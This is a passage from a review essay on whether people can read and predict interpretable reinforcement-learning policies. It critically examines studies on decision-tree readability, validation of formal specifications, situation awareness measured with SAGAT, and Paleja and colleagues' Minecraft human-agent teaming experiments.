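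Both numbers depend on how a programmer has written the policy down. A linear policy gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and picks the action with the highest score. In code it may appear as the single instruction "predict", with all the arithmetic hidden in a software library. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* each policy first, which means rewriting it as a plain Python program that spells out every calculation in order. One of their examples drives a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the unfolded program computes three scores:

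- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. To work this out, a person needs six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, which are exactly the steps in the unfolded program.

When Kohler and colleagues measured the policies in their original form, policies of the same type were almost equally readable regardless of how many parameters they had. This contradicts earlier research in which people judged trees of different sizes differently. Once they unfolded the policies, readability did depend on size. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. The two measures thus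 reproduce Lipton's distinction, and neither type of policy is more readable on both.

Kohler and colleagues then tested whether more readable policies earn less reward. In Lunar Lander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best balance of the two. In Pong, a tree offered the best balance, and only policies that were at least somewhat readable solved the game at all. The researchers suggest that a simpler policy may generalise better. But none of their small policies could solve Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, compared with 20 for Pong. Of the task properties they used to predict how fast a task's good policies would run, the number of features in the state was by far the most important.

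These measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, too many to test with volunteers, but they can't show that a person will get the answer right. A processor compares 14,173.283 with 8,493.874 as easily as it checks whether a soup is ready, whereas a person may find the numbers harder, lose their place, or assume that the agent will do the sensible thing. A smaller program can also be harder to follow, for example when a variable is renamed from "soup_ready" to "f1". Kohler and colleagues had no human participants. They supported their measures by showing that the results agree with earlier user studies, most of which concerned models that classify data. They also note that someone supervising an agent would read the policy repeatedly until the task ends, so effort per action may not be the right unit.

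### Checking whether a set of rules is safe

Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, published in 2023 and 2024, provide some of the most discouraging evidence from human participants. Participants read rules for an agent in a grid game and judged whether the agent would always win if it followed them.

The rules were in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Its two main operators are G, for "globally", and F, for "finally". G[0,20] means that something holds at every step from 0 to 20, and F[0,30] means that it holds at some step from 0 to 30. Suppose an agent wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent, who stands still. An invented specification might read:

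G[0,20](more than one square from the opponent) and F[0,30](at the goal)

An agent could obey this specification and still lose. For example, it could keep its distance for 20 steps, bump into the opponent at step 25 and reach the goal at step 30. The specification is therefore invalid, but it looks safe, and it is easy to imagine a path that obeys it and wins. A reader who stops after finding one such path will approve the specification by mistake.

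Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults problems of this kind in a game of capture the flag. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited specialists from research groups that work on formal methods (the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems). After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. They classified each one as valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because it allows the agent to lose. Participants earned more for correct answers.

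The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but because half of the 60 specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would average about 50%.

People leaned towards answering "valid". They were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss, and the second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding a single winning plan. This bias is dangerous when people check a machine for safety, because it leads them to approve specifications that permit failure.

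The experiment also compared presenting the same rules as a formula, as indented English text and as a decision tree. The format made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and they disagreed about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. These trees were used to check whether the rules allowed a complete path through the grid, whereas an agent's policy tree gives the next action. The result is a reason not to assume that trees are easy to read, but it doesn't measure how well people read policy trees.

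On average, people were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a practical guide to correctness. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

In the 2024 follow-up, Hurley and colleagues tried to help by making people work through examples. They borrowed the idea of *active learning* from education, where it means that students do something with the material as well as reading it. Each participant judged ten specifications in a simpler game, in which the agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near a stationary opponent. This time there were only two answers, valid and invalid. The 55 people who completed the study included four who talked through their reasoning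 aloud and whom the researchers analysed separately. The others belonged to one of three groups:

- A control group read the specification and answered.
- A second group had to draw example paths first. To answer "valid", they had to supply three paths that obeyed the rules and won. To answer "invalid", they had to supply one that obeyed the rules and lost.
- A third group did the same, and a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

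| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. These figures exclude eight participants who the researchers judged had given up. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and produced no clear gain. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues also point out that most of the strong results for active learning come from courses lasting a semester or more.

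Average accuracy was 65% in the 2024 experiment and 45% in the other, but the two figures can't be compared because the 2024 participants played a different game and chose between two answers instead of three. Whether a specification was really valid had no significant effect in 2024, so the bias towards approval did not clearly reappear. Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

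In the follow-up, 34% of the paths drawn by people in the group without feedback broke the rules they were meant to illustrate, so much of the trouble lay in applying the rules to a single case. But when a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it. This would happen if some people drew legal winning paths and concluded that all legal paths win, while others got the right answer with the help of an illegal path. The researchers suspect that drawing examples focuses people on a small part of what the rules allow.

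One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and then checking whether the rules would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and show them to the reader. A designer could apply the same idea to a policy tree by showing players the few states in which the agent does something they wouldn't expect, such as setting down an onion when a pot is nearly full.

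### Whether this is a fair comparison with a game partner

Defenders of readable policies can object that checking a specification is much harder than predicting a teammate's next move, and they are largely right. Hurley and colleagues concede that validation is unusually demanding because the person has to foresee every consequence of the rules. To approve a specification, a reader must be sure about all the paths it allows, since one exception makes the answer wrong, whereas a partner in *Overcooked* only has to predict one action for one state.

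An STL specification limits what an agent may do but usually leaves many options open, so even a perfect reader can't say which path the agent will take. A policy tree gives the agent's action, or at least the odds of each action. The specifications in the 2024 study were also long, with between 43 and 97 symbols, whereas the small onion-or-dish tree has two questions.

Some evidence suggests that people do better on narrower questions. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. Accuracy was higher than in Siu and colleagues' own experiment, but the two are not directly comparable, because Greenman and colleagues' participants had only two answers to choose from and were either researchers who had used the logic or students taking a course in it.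 In a different formal language, students who had taken a course were better at recognising symbols (89% correct) than at reasoning with them, both when drawing logical implications (79%) and when handling incomplete operations (63%).

So 45% and 65% are not estimates of how often a player will correctly predict a chef's next action from a tree, and the rate for a two-question tree could be far higher. The finding about confidence does carry over. If trained specialists feel equally sure of their right and wrong answers, an experimenter can't establish that players understand a tree by asking them whether they do.

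The objection also applies only to tracing. A player who wants to know if an agent will *ever* block the serving counter is asking about every state, as the participants in these experiments were, and may make the same mistake of checking a few cases and assuming the others match. The risk is small for a tree with three leaves and increases as the tree gets larger.

### Predicting one action at a time

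Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for single actions. They ran the sessions in 2018 with 124 participants at Oregon State University, none of them computer science majors or people who had taken a course in AI. The agent was a set of small neural networks that controlled a tank. At each of 14 decision points it chose one of four objects to attack, and participants clicked on the object they expected it to choose. They then saw what the agent did, together with whatever explanation their group received:

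- The control group got no explanation.
- One group saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the networks' output.
- Another saw *reward bars*, which break down the future points the agent expects from each option, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or for damage to a friendly one.
- The last group saw both.

Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help if people learned something from it that applied to later decisions.

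At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, which saw none, but did not reliably make better predictions. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations predicted worst of the four groups and the control group predicted best. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One control participant predicted this for that reason, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine several factors and picked the wrong target. Some people who saw both explanations complained that there was too much information to process.

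However, the evidence that explanations harmed prediction is thin. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. The stronger evidence is that the control group came first at the same three decisions. Anderson and colleagues support their reading mainly with what participants wrote. They did not average over all 14 decisions because the explanations seemed to help in some situations and hinder in others. For example, the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, and people who had seen the reward bars predicted this better than those who hadn't. Even so, 77% of all participants chose the wrong object at one of these decisions. No group showed signs of improving during the session.

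The study shows that a person can describe an agent well and still fail to predict it. Participants never saw the agent's policy, so the study does not show that reading one has this effect. It used external explanations, saliency maps and reward bars, which show what influenced a choice but leave the participant to infer the rule. Participants also had eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than a player has while a soup is cooking, and several still felt short of time.

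More recent studies have given people the tree itself. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a 2025 method for turning a trained neural network into a simpler model, from simple tasks with two actions to Atari games. Its human study included a *policy-comprehension task*, in which people used the tree to work out the action for a given state. A companion paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), describes a similar study in more detail. Fifty participants each traced a tree for four states of Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers recorded their answers, their response times and how much they trusted the tree.

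The trees in these papers are short but strange to read. A neural network first compresses the game screen into 16 numbers, and the tree asks about those. In the worked example by Qian and Zhao, the reader goes through three steps:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? It is 8,493.874, so go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? It is 530.9578, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? It is 5,753.206, so go left again and reach action 7.

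Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is. In one of the four questions for participants, feature 12 was 6,892.513, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 2 was 6,187.522. All three answers are left, as in the example, so the action is again 7.

Neither habit nor common sense about the game can help with a task like this, so a correct answer shows that the person followed the branches. For the same reason, it is only weak evidence of the understanding a teammate needs. A person who knows that feature 12 is below its threshold doesn't know whether a ghost is near, and couldn't recognise the situation on the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features have no clear meaning. When they had a language model put one decision into plain English, it explained that the agent acted as it did because one numbered feature was above its threshold and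 two others were below theirs. By contrast, players can see the features in the *Overcooked* trees, such as "a soup is ready".

The study also had no group without the tree, so it can't show how much the tree contributed to accuracy. *ReShap* charts the answers to each of the four questions and concludes that the method preserves human comprehension, which is a weaker claim than that it improves comprehension. It is also unclear whether the two papers report separate experiments. The questions printed in *ReShap* concern features 2, 4 and 12, with values in the thousands. They fit the tree in the SILVER paper but not the one in *ReShap*, which starts with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. Readers should probably not count the two papers as independent results. Both papers credit the format of the task to Kohler and colleagues, who did not test any people.

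These trees are also distilled from a neural network, so when the network plays, a perfect reader of the tree is right only as often as the two agree. In Lunar Lander, one of the *ReShap* trees chose the same action as its network in 78% of states, which limits prediction just as a random leaf does. *ReShap* prints trees that stop after three questions to keep them legible, but it scores the full trees.

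### Questions about a team of agents

The studies so far involve one agent. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of cooperating agents, each of which follows its own policy and sees only part of the situation. Their example is a human operator who oversees several rescue robots and wants to know which robot will do what, and in what order.

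The researchers run the team of robots and summarise what happens in a diagram, because printing every robot's policy would give the operator a great deal to read and still wouldn't show how the policies interact. Each node in the diagram is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow from one task to another means that the first must come before the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain.

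A program uses diagrams of many runs to answer three types of question: which conditions lead to an action ("When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?"), which condition is missing when the robots don't act ("Why don't they do it when only task A is complete?"), and what comes next ("What do the robots do after task C?"). These closely match the test formats described above, except that the program does the searching that a tree reader has to do alone. To answer the "when" question, it compares the situations in which the robots did task C with those in which they didn't, finds the shortest logical formula that separates them, and turns that formula into a sentence. A typical answer is that task A must be complete and that task B *may* need to be.

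The word "may" marks what the diagrams leave uncertain, just as the 0.7 and 0.3 in the small *Overcooked* tree show when a reader shouldn't be sure.

In two user studies, people answered questions about the agents' behaviour significantly more accurately when they had the summaries and explanations, and they rated their own understanding and satisfaction higher. These results are more encouraging than those from the logic experiments, and they concern cooperative agents. One likely reason is that the explanations dealt with named tasks and answered the kinds of question people were asked, so people didn't have to derive everything from a formula.

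The participants, though, answered as observers rather than teammates. The method also describes only how the agents behaved in a set of recorded or simulated runs, so the summary omits any habit that didn't appear in them. If Boggess and colleagues recorded a chef working with a human player, the diagrams would also partly reflect that player's choices, and a new partner who carried onions at different moments might see the tasks happen in another order. A policy tree avoids this problem because it gives the agent's response to whatever the new partner does.

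## Awareness of a teammate's decisions during a task

In a test of simulatability, the experimenter describes the state, for example that a soup is ready and the player's hands are empty, and asks what the agent will do. During a game, players have to find out the state themselves while doing their own job. Someone who has memorized an agent's decision tree will still predict the wrong action if they haven't noticed that a soup has finished cooking.

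*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of a situation as it changes. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and has three levels. As the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets them out, they are perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. Suppose you are building a house while an agent gathers materials and leaves them in a shared chest:

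- **Level 1, perception.** The agent is chopping wood, and the chest holds two blocks of stone.
- **Level 2, comprehension.** Two blocks are too few to finish the wall, and the agent is chopping because wood is short, so no stone is on its way.
- **Level 3, projection.** The agent will turn to stone once it has delivered the wood, but you will run out before then unless you mine some yourself.

Researchers who study AI teammates often use a narrower version of situation awareness that covers only the agent, not the rest of the task environment. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) describes a framework by Chen and colleagues in which an agent tells its user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Two studies can therefore both report "level 2 awareness" after asking people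 different things.

### How awareness differs from simulation and from a mental model

A *mental model* is a person's lasting picture of how the agent behaves, which may be wrong. The National Academies describe situation awareness as something people update continually within mental models, which are more general and change more slowly. For example, the belief that the agent gathers wood before stone is part of a mental model and may hold for the whole game, while the belief that it is carrying three pieces of wood is part of situation awareness and may be out of date in seconds. Simulatability concerns how well a person can work out the agent's action from its written policy. People can build a mental model by reading the policy or by watching the agent.

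A *shared mental model* is a set of expectations that teammates hold in common, such as who does which job and how the team will coordinate. A person can understand the agent accurately without sharing a mental model with it. For example, you may know that the agent's policy suits a partner who also gathers, but if you plan to do all the building and leave the gathering to the agent, the team has no common plan. The National Academies note that shared mental models are hard to measure objectively, whereas situation awareness has well-developed objective measures. This is one reason to measure awareness even when researchers mainly want to know how well teammates understand each other.

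Awareness and simulation overlap at level 3. Write ŝ for the state as the person believes it to be, and π̂ for the policy as the person understands it. If the policy has one action for each state, the prediction is

predicted action = π̂(ŝ)

A simulatability test gives the player the true state, so it checks only π̂. During a game, the player must also judge the state correctly. If a player knows the relevant facts 80% of the time and applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the player gets both right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The predictions may be right somewhat more often, because a mistaken fact sometimes leads to the same leaf of the tree. A clearer display of the kitchen would raise the 80%, and a clearer tree would raise the 90%.

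People can also have awareness without simulating anything. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each flew an aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based agent flew a second one. One group of 20 practised a round with the agent but never saw its rules. After the game, about 90% of this group correctly answered whether the agent would turn aside to identify nearby targets on its way to an area it had orders to search. A player who has learned this by watching the agent has level 3 awareness, because they can tell whether to expect a detour when they see an unidentified target beside its route.

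Conversely, a person may be able to simulate an agent's decisions without being aware of them during a task. Another 20 people in the same experiment read a six-page description of the agent, including how it chooses targets. By default, it flies to the nearest one that fits its current search priorities. A reader can apply this rule correctly to a map on paper but still not know where the agent is heading while trying to keep their own aircraft out of weapon range. Eight of the 20 readers told Bowers and colleagues that they needed one or two rounds before they could use the description.

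### Stopping the game to ask questions

The main objective measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also introduced. The experimenter stops the task at a moment the participant can't foresee, blanks the display, and asks factual questions about the situation at that point. Because the display is blank, participants have to answer from what they already know. The task then resumes, and the experimenter can check the answers against what was happening when it stopped.

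A common alternative is to survey people after the task. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) lists such surveys and SAGAT as the two main tools in the field. Surveys don't interrupt the task, but people who rate their own awareness may not know what they missed, and people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in the experiments on formal specifications.

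Stopping the task also has drawbacks. Paleja and colleagues (2021) cite research linking interruptions to worse performance, more stress and a greater likelihood of failure. A pause also gives players extra time to think, which may help most when the tree is complicated. The questions can also act as hints, because a player who has just had to say how much wood is in the chest will probably look at the chest more often afterwards.

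Many researchers accept these drawbacks. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), experimenters stopped each trial four times and asked two of six questions aloud. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes pausing each session five times to ask questions about robot vehicles at all three levels. If every group gets the same pauses, comparisons between groups can still be fair, though the pauses may help one group more than another.

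Paleja and colleagues tested awareness in one experiment and the speed of human-agent teams in another, with 30 participants, so that the pauses would not affect their measure of teamwork. As a result, a person's awareness score cannot be compared with the same person's performance as a teammate. For the team experiment, the researchers labelled each type of explanation with the levels of awareness it had supported in the awareness experiment. This assumes that people who are busy playing would reach the same levels.

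### The house-building experiment

In the awareness experiment, a person and an agent work together on a four-level house in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft objects and build. The house has almost 90 parts: two kinds of plank, two kinds of stone, stairs, doors, fences and gates. Coloured markers on the ground show where the parts go. Only the person can build. The agent can chop wood, mine stone, and craft planks, sticks, axes and pickaxes, and it leaves what it doesn't need in a chest that both can use. They can't message each other, but the person's screen includes a live view of the game from the agent's position.

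The agent's policy has two levels, and each level is a decision tree with two questions on every path and four leaves. The upper tree classifies what the person is doing, for example building, chopping or crafting. The lower tree takes that classification as one of its inputs and selects the agent's next action. After finishing the action, the agent puts its surplus in the chest and the cycle starts again. The upper tree stays the same throughout, but there is a different lower tree for each of the five phases of building the house. Paleja and colleagues wrote all the trees by hand and tuned their thresholds in a pilot study with 30 people, to make the agent as cooperative as possible.

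Forty-eight people, aged 18 to 58 but with an average age of about 22, took part online. They did not play. Each watched three episodes of about ten minutes, one in each of three conditions, in random order:

- With *no explanation*, they saw the person's view and the agent's view of the game and nothing else.
- With a *status explanation*, they also saw short phrases taken from the leaves the agent had reached, such as "Mine Andesite Stone" for its own action or "Human is Building" for its classification of the person.
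- With the *decision tree*, they saw the policy itself, with the path currently in use highlighted.

The episode stopped every two minutes for a SAGAT test, five times in all. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions per level, drawn from a larger pool.

| Level | Questions in the pool | What they ask | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | What the person and the agent are doing, how much wood and stone each of them and the chest holds, how many blocks are on the house | about 25% |
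| 2 | 17 | True or false: whether the agent's current strategy allows a certain action, or takes a certain fact into account | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | What the agent will do next, or what would make it do something the person wants | about 25% |

At level 1, scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions. At level 2, participants scored higher with the status explanation than with no explanation, and significantly higher with the tree than with the status explanation. At level 3, they scored higher with the tree than with no explanation. The researchers report no significant benefit from the status explanation, and no significant difference between it and the tree.

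Paleja and colleagues publish the average scores only as a bar chart, but their test statistics give a rough idea of the size of the effects. For level 2, they used Friedman's test, which ranks the three conditions by each person's scores and asks whether the rankings agree. It gave a value of 34.2. The largest possible value with 48 people and three conditions is 96, so

W = 34.2 / (48 × 2) ≈ 0.36

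W, known as Kendall's coefficient of concordance, is 0 if people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 if everyone's scores put the conditions in the same order. A value of 0.36 means a clear tendency with plenty of exceptions. For level 3, they used an analysis of variance, which gave F(2, 94) = 4.01. The corresponding measure of size is

partial η² = (2 × 4.01) / (2 × 4.01 + 94) ≈ 0.08

The type of explanation accounts for about 8% of the variation in level 3 scores that remains after removing stable differences between people. This result is statistically significant (p is about 0.02) but much weaker than the level 2 result. Neither number measures how many more questions a typical person got right.

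### What the questions measured

Paleja and colleagues interpret the level 1 result as showing that the two views of the game were enough for people to perceive what was going on. The result may also reflect the choice of questions. Ten of the 12 questions in the pool are about quantities, such as how much stone the agent is carrying, which an explanation like "Mine Andesite Stone" doesn't give. The explanations bear directly only on the other two, about what the agent and the person are doing. Similar scores also don't show that the views were enough, because all three could be poor.

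The level 2 questions do not closely match Endsley's idea of comprehension. In the building example, comprehension meant realising that two blocks of stone won't finish the wall, but the experiment asked whether the agent considers things such as having a pickaxe. Anyone who has just looked at the tree can answer that by remembering whether "pickaxe" appeared in it, without knowing whether the agent has one. The questions do test some awareness, because the lower tree changes between phases and a viewer has to notice the change. Still, the largest effect in the study is mostly evidence that people can remember the contents of a small tree for a few seconds after it disappears.

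Level 3 has a similar problem. Only one of the six questions in the pool is about what the agent will do next. The other five are about what would lead it to do something, such as which conditions must hold before it will mine cobblestone. Knowing this is useful to a teammate, but people can answer most of these five questions from the tree without knowing what is happening in the game. In the notation above, the questions test π̂ but hardly test ŝ. The benefit at level 3 is therefore stronger evidence that people can use a readable policy than that it keeps them aware of events.

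The timing of the pauses may also have helped viewers who had the tree. The pauses came every two minutes with the same kinds of question, so viewers could learn what to expect. Those with the tree on screen could prepare by studying it, while those without an explanation had nowhere to look up the answers. However, random order may have made the tree's advantage look smaller than it was. People who saw the tree in their first episode could carry what they had learned into the episodes without it, which would raise the scores in those conditions.

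This experiment differs from real teamwork mainly in that the participants had nothing else to do. They could read the tree for two minutes at a time while watching someone else build a house. A player has to find stone, place blocks and avoid falling, and looking at the tree takes time from those tasks. Viewers also had to follow both the agent and the person whose choices it responded to, whereas players know their own intentions. That may make watching harder than playing in one respect, but I expect the viewers' undivided attention to matter more when the information is a tree that takes effort to read.

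The finding is also limited because the trees were written by hand. The researchers chose features with obvious meanings and kept every path to two questions. A learned tree can be just as small, like the two- and three-leaf trees in the 2024 Overcooked-AI experiment, but its rules may not look sensible. Viewers of the Minecraft agent could rely on common sense because its designers had tuned it to be helpful.

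### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Bowers and colleagues fill one of these gaps by questioning participants during their surveillance game. Each participant flew four four-minute rounds with three SAGAT tests per round, answering 48 questions in all. Twenty participants had read about the agent, 20 had practised with it, and a control group of 20 had learned only how to give it commands. Awareness scores were similar in all three groups.

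This agrees with the Minecraft result at level 1 but doesn't test the higher levels, because the questions were about things like the positions of the two aircraft and their remaining health. A description of how the agent chooses targets doesn't show where it is. The closest measure of the higher levels is a quiz after the last round, in which participants predicted what the agent would do in three situations. The readers averaged 1.85 out of 3, those who had practised 1.84 and the control group 1.50, but the differences were not significant. If each question had two possible answers, as the published example did, the control group did no better than guessing.

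People may not retain a rule after learning it, as one quiz question shows. In automatic mode, the agent concentrates on one quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more unknown targets than the next. When the quiz asked about a quarter with six more, only 45% of participants who had read the policy answered correctly, compared with 47% of those who had practised and 30% of the control group. Most participants said in interviews that the formulas behind the agent's priorities were too complex to use during the game, but 23 of the 60 said that understanding how the agent made decisions was valuable because it let them anticipate its actions.

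The readers in this experiment had the rules only before the game, while the Minecraft viewers had them on screen until seconds before each test. That may be why reading had a clear effect only in the Minecraft study. The difference could also arise because the quiz in this experiment was very short and everyone had watched the agent for 16 minutes before taking it. An experiment could test whether timing matters by giving one group the rules before the game and another group the rules throughout, and asking both groups the same questions.

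*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern with a physical robot. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The robot searched for stations that needed human help, and the participants walked to each one and worked on a word puzzle there. Half the potential stations were decoys, so participants couldn't know where to go next until the robot had scanned them. Some participants followed the robot on a phone map. The others wore augmented-reality glasses that showed the same information over the room, including red arrows on the floor for the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path.

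The researchers used SAGAT to test all three levels of awareness of both the robot and the surroundings. The glasses improved level 1 awareness of the robot but did not improve levels 2 or 3, or awareness of the surroundings at any level. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with the glasses shifted attention from the map to the virtual graphics instead of to the room.

In Minecraft, the explanations raised levels 2 and 3 but did not change level 1. The two results are compatible because Qu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same information, and neither included the rule by which the robot chose its path. People find it easier to answer questions about what they have been shown, whether that is a robot's location or its rule. Qu and colleagues' study also had only 30 people in two groups, so it could have missed modest gains at the higher levels. Its eye-tracking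 result shows that a display about a teammate can take attention away from everything else, including hazards unrelated to the teammate, and a decision tree on a player's screen could do the same.

None of these experiments tested awareness of an agent with a learned policy. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) criticised earlier research for relying on hand-written policies and used a learned one in Overcooked-AI. The policy's upper level picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a program turns that choice into a status explanation. The 38 players read the explanations, heard them or received none. The study measured scores, workload and players' opinions of the agent, but not awareness.

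The agent could choose a new subtask at every timestep, and in pilot tests a continuous stream of explanations overwhelmed people. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore showed a message only at useful moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between messages. Sometimes the agent abandoned a subtask halfway through, so the message no longer matched what it was doing. Several players in the written-message group said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later rounds.

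## Whether seeing the policy during play helps the team

People who watched the Minecraft house-building game understood the agent better when they could see its decision tree, but they had nothing else to do. For the tree to make a working team faster, four more things have to be true:

1. The player reads the display.
2. Reading it costs less time and attention than it saves.
3. It gives the player a prediction that they wouldn't have made anyway.
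4. The player can act on that prediction.

Suppose a player looks at the display before a fraction r of decisions, and each look costs c seconds. A fraction n of the looks reveal something new. In a fraction a of those cases the player can use it, which saves g seconds. The average gain per decision is

gain = r · (n · a · g − c)

The player spends c seconds on every look but saves g seconds on only some of them. As an invented example, let r = 0.6, a = 0.5, g = 8 and c = 2. A beginner who learns something from 60% of looks gains 0.6 × (2.4 − 2) = 0.24 seconds per decision. A practised player who already guesses the agent's moves, and so learns something from only 30% of looks, loses 0.6 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.48 seconds per decision. The same tree can therefore help one player and slow another, even if both read it perfectly.

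### Building the house against the clock

In their second 2021 experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people play the human part in the house-building task. The players were 18 to 23 years old and had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers measured how long each pair took to finish the house.

Players first completed a tutorial level and built the whole house alone while the agent stood idle. They then built it three more times with the agent: once with no explanation, once with a status explanation and once with the decision tree, in random order. Before the build with the tree, they answered questions to show that they could read one. The researchers told them that they would meet three different agents, but all three followed the same policy.

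For 15 players, the explanations covered both levels of the policy: how the agent classified the player's behaviour and how it chose its own action. The other 15 saw only how it chose its action.

The solo building times fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues analysed separately, calling the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The effect sizes and p-values below come from the published test statistics. Partial η² is roughly the share of variation in building time that the comparison accounts for, after excluding variation explained by other factors in the analysis.

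| Players | Comparison | Result | Test | p | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | No explanation, status, tree | Fastest with status | F(2, 22) = 4.67 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Experts | Explanation or none | Slower with an explanation | t(33) = 2.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Experts | Both policy levels or one | Slower with both | F(1, 15) = 5.27 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Novices finished significantly sooner with the status explanation than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. The amount of policy information made no significant difference to them. The test for experts appears to combine the two kinds of explanation, because its 33 degrees of freedom match a single comparison with 17 people doing three builds each, so it doesn't show that the tree in particular slowed them. The paper gives no average building times, so it is unclear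 how many minutes an explanation saved or added.

Both novices and experts rated the agent with the tree higher than the unexplained agent on positive teammate traits (F(2, 56) = 3.16, partial η² ≈ 0.10), working alliance (F = 4.08, partial η² ≈ 0.13), closeness (F = 7.29, partial η² ≈ 0.21) and intelligence. The result for teammate traits is almost exactly at the threshold of significance. The agent's policy was the same each time, so the display probably caused these differences. According to the paper's discussion, all users also found the agent with the tree more trustworthy, but the results show this only for the 15 players who saw one level of the policy. Ratings of likability and of how fluently the team worked did not differ significantly.

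### Attention cost and other explanations

Paleja and colleagues attribute the results to attention. On their account, a short phrase gives novices useful information and takes little effort to read, while a tree takes more effort than it is worth. Experts already have a good idea of what a helpful agent will do, so even a short explanation distracts them. Experts who saw both levels of the policy slowed down further, which fits this account because they had more to read.

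The experiment didn't measure attention directly, for example by tracking players' eyes. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and their answers did not differ significantly between explanations or between amounts of policy information. This is some evidence against information overload, but a questionnaire given after a long build could easily miss the distraction of many two-second glances.

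A second possibility is that players had little left to learn about the agent. It put any materials beyond two of a kind in the shared chest, and if it got stuck or took longer than nine seconds to reach something, it teleported there. Players knew this in advance, had a list of everything the agent could do, and could see its view of the game. An expert could build and check the chest now and then. This would explain why experts gained nothing from seeing the policy, but not why they got slower, unless reading the policy also slowed them down. Players may also have wasted time trying to steer the agent. Its choices depended on what it inferred the player was doing, and a player who could see that rule might change jobs to trigger a particular branch.

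The result could also be largely due to chance. Paleja and colleagues divided the players after looking at the data. They based the split on solo building times, which are separate from the outcome, so it isn't circular. But a researcher who can choose how to divide 30 people has several chances to find a significant result. The paper reports the effect of explanations on speed only within the two clusters, not for all 30 players together, and doesn't directly test whether novices and experts responded differently. A Bonferroni correction for the three tests in the table would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and none of them would pass. The comparison between amounts of policy information is also between small groups of experts, so a few naturally fast builders in one group could have produced the difference.

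The study therefore gives no evidence that showing the tree on screen speeds up a team, and some evidence that showing a short phrase helps less skilled players. The claim that explanations harm experts is often repeated, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The agent was an assistant that could not build, and its hand-written trees had only four leaves each, so these results may not hold for an equal partner or a larger tree.

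### Whether players read the messages and can act on them

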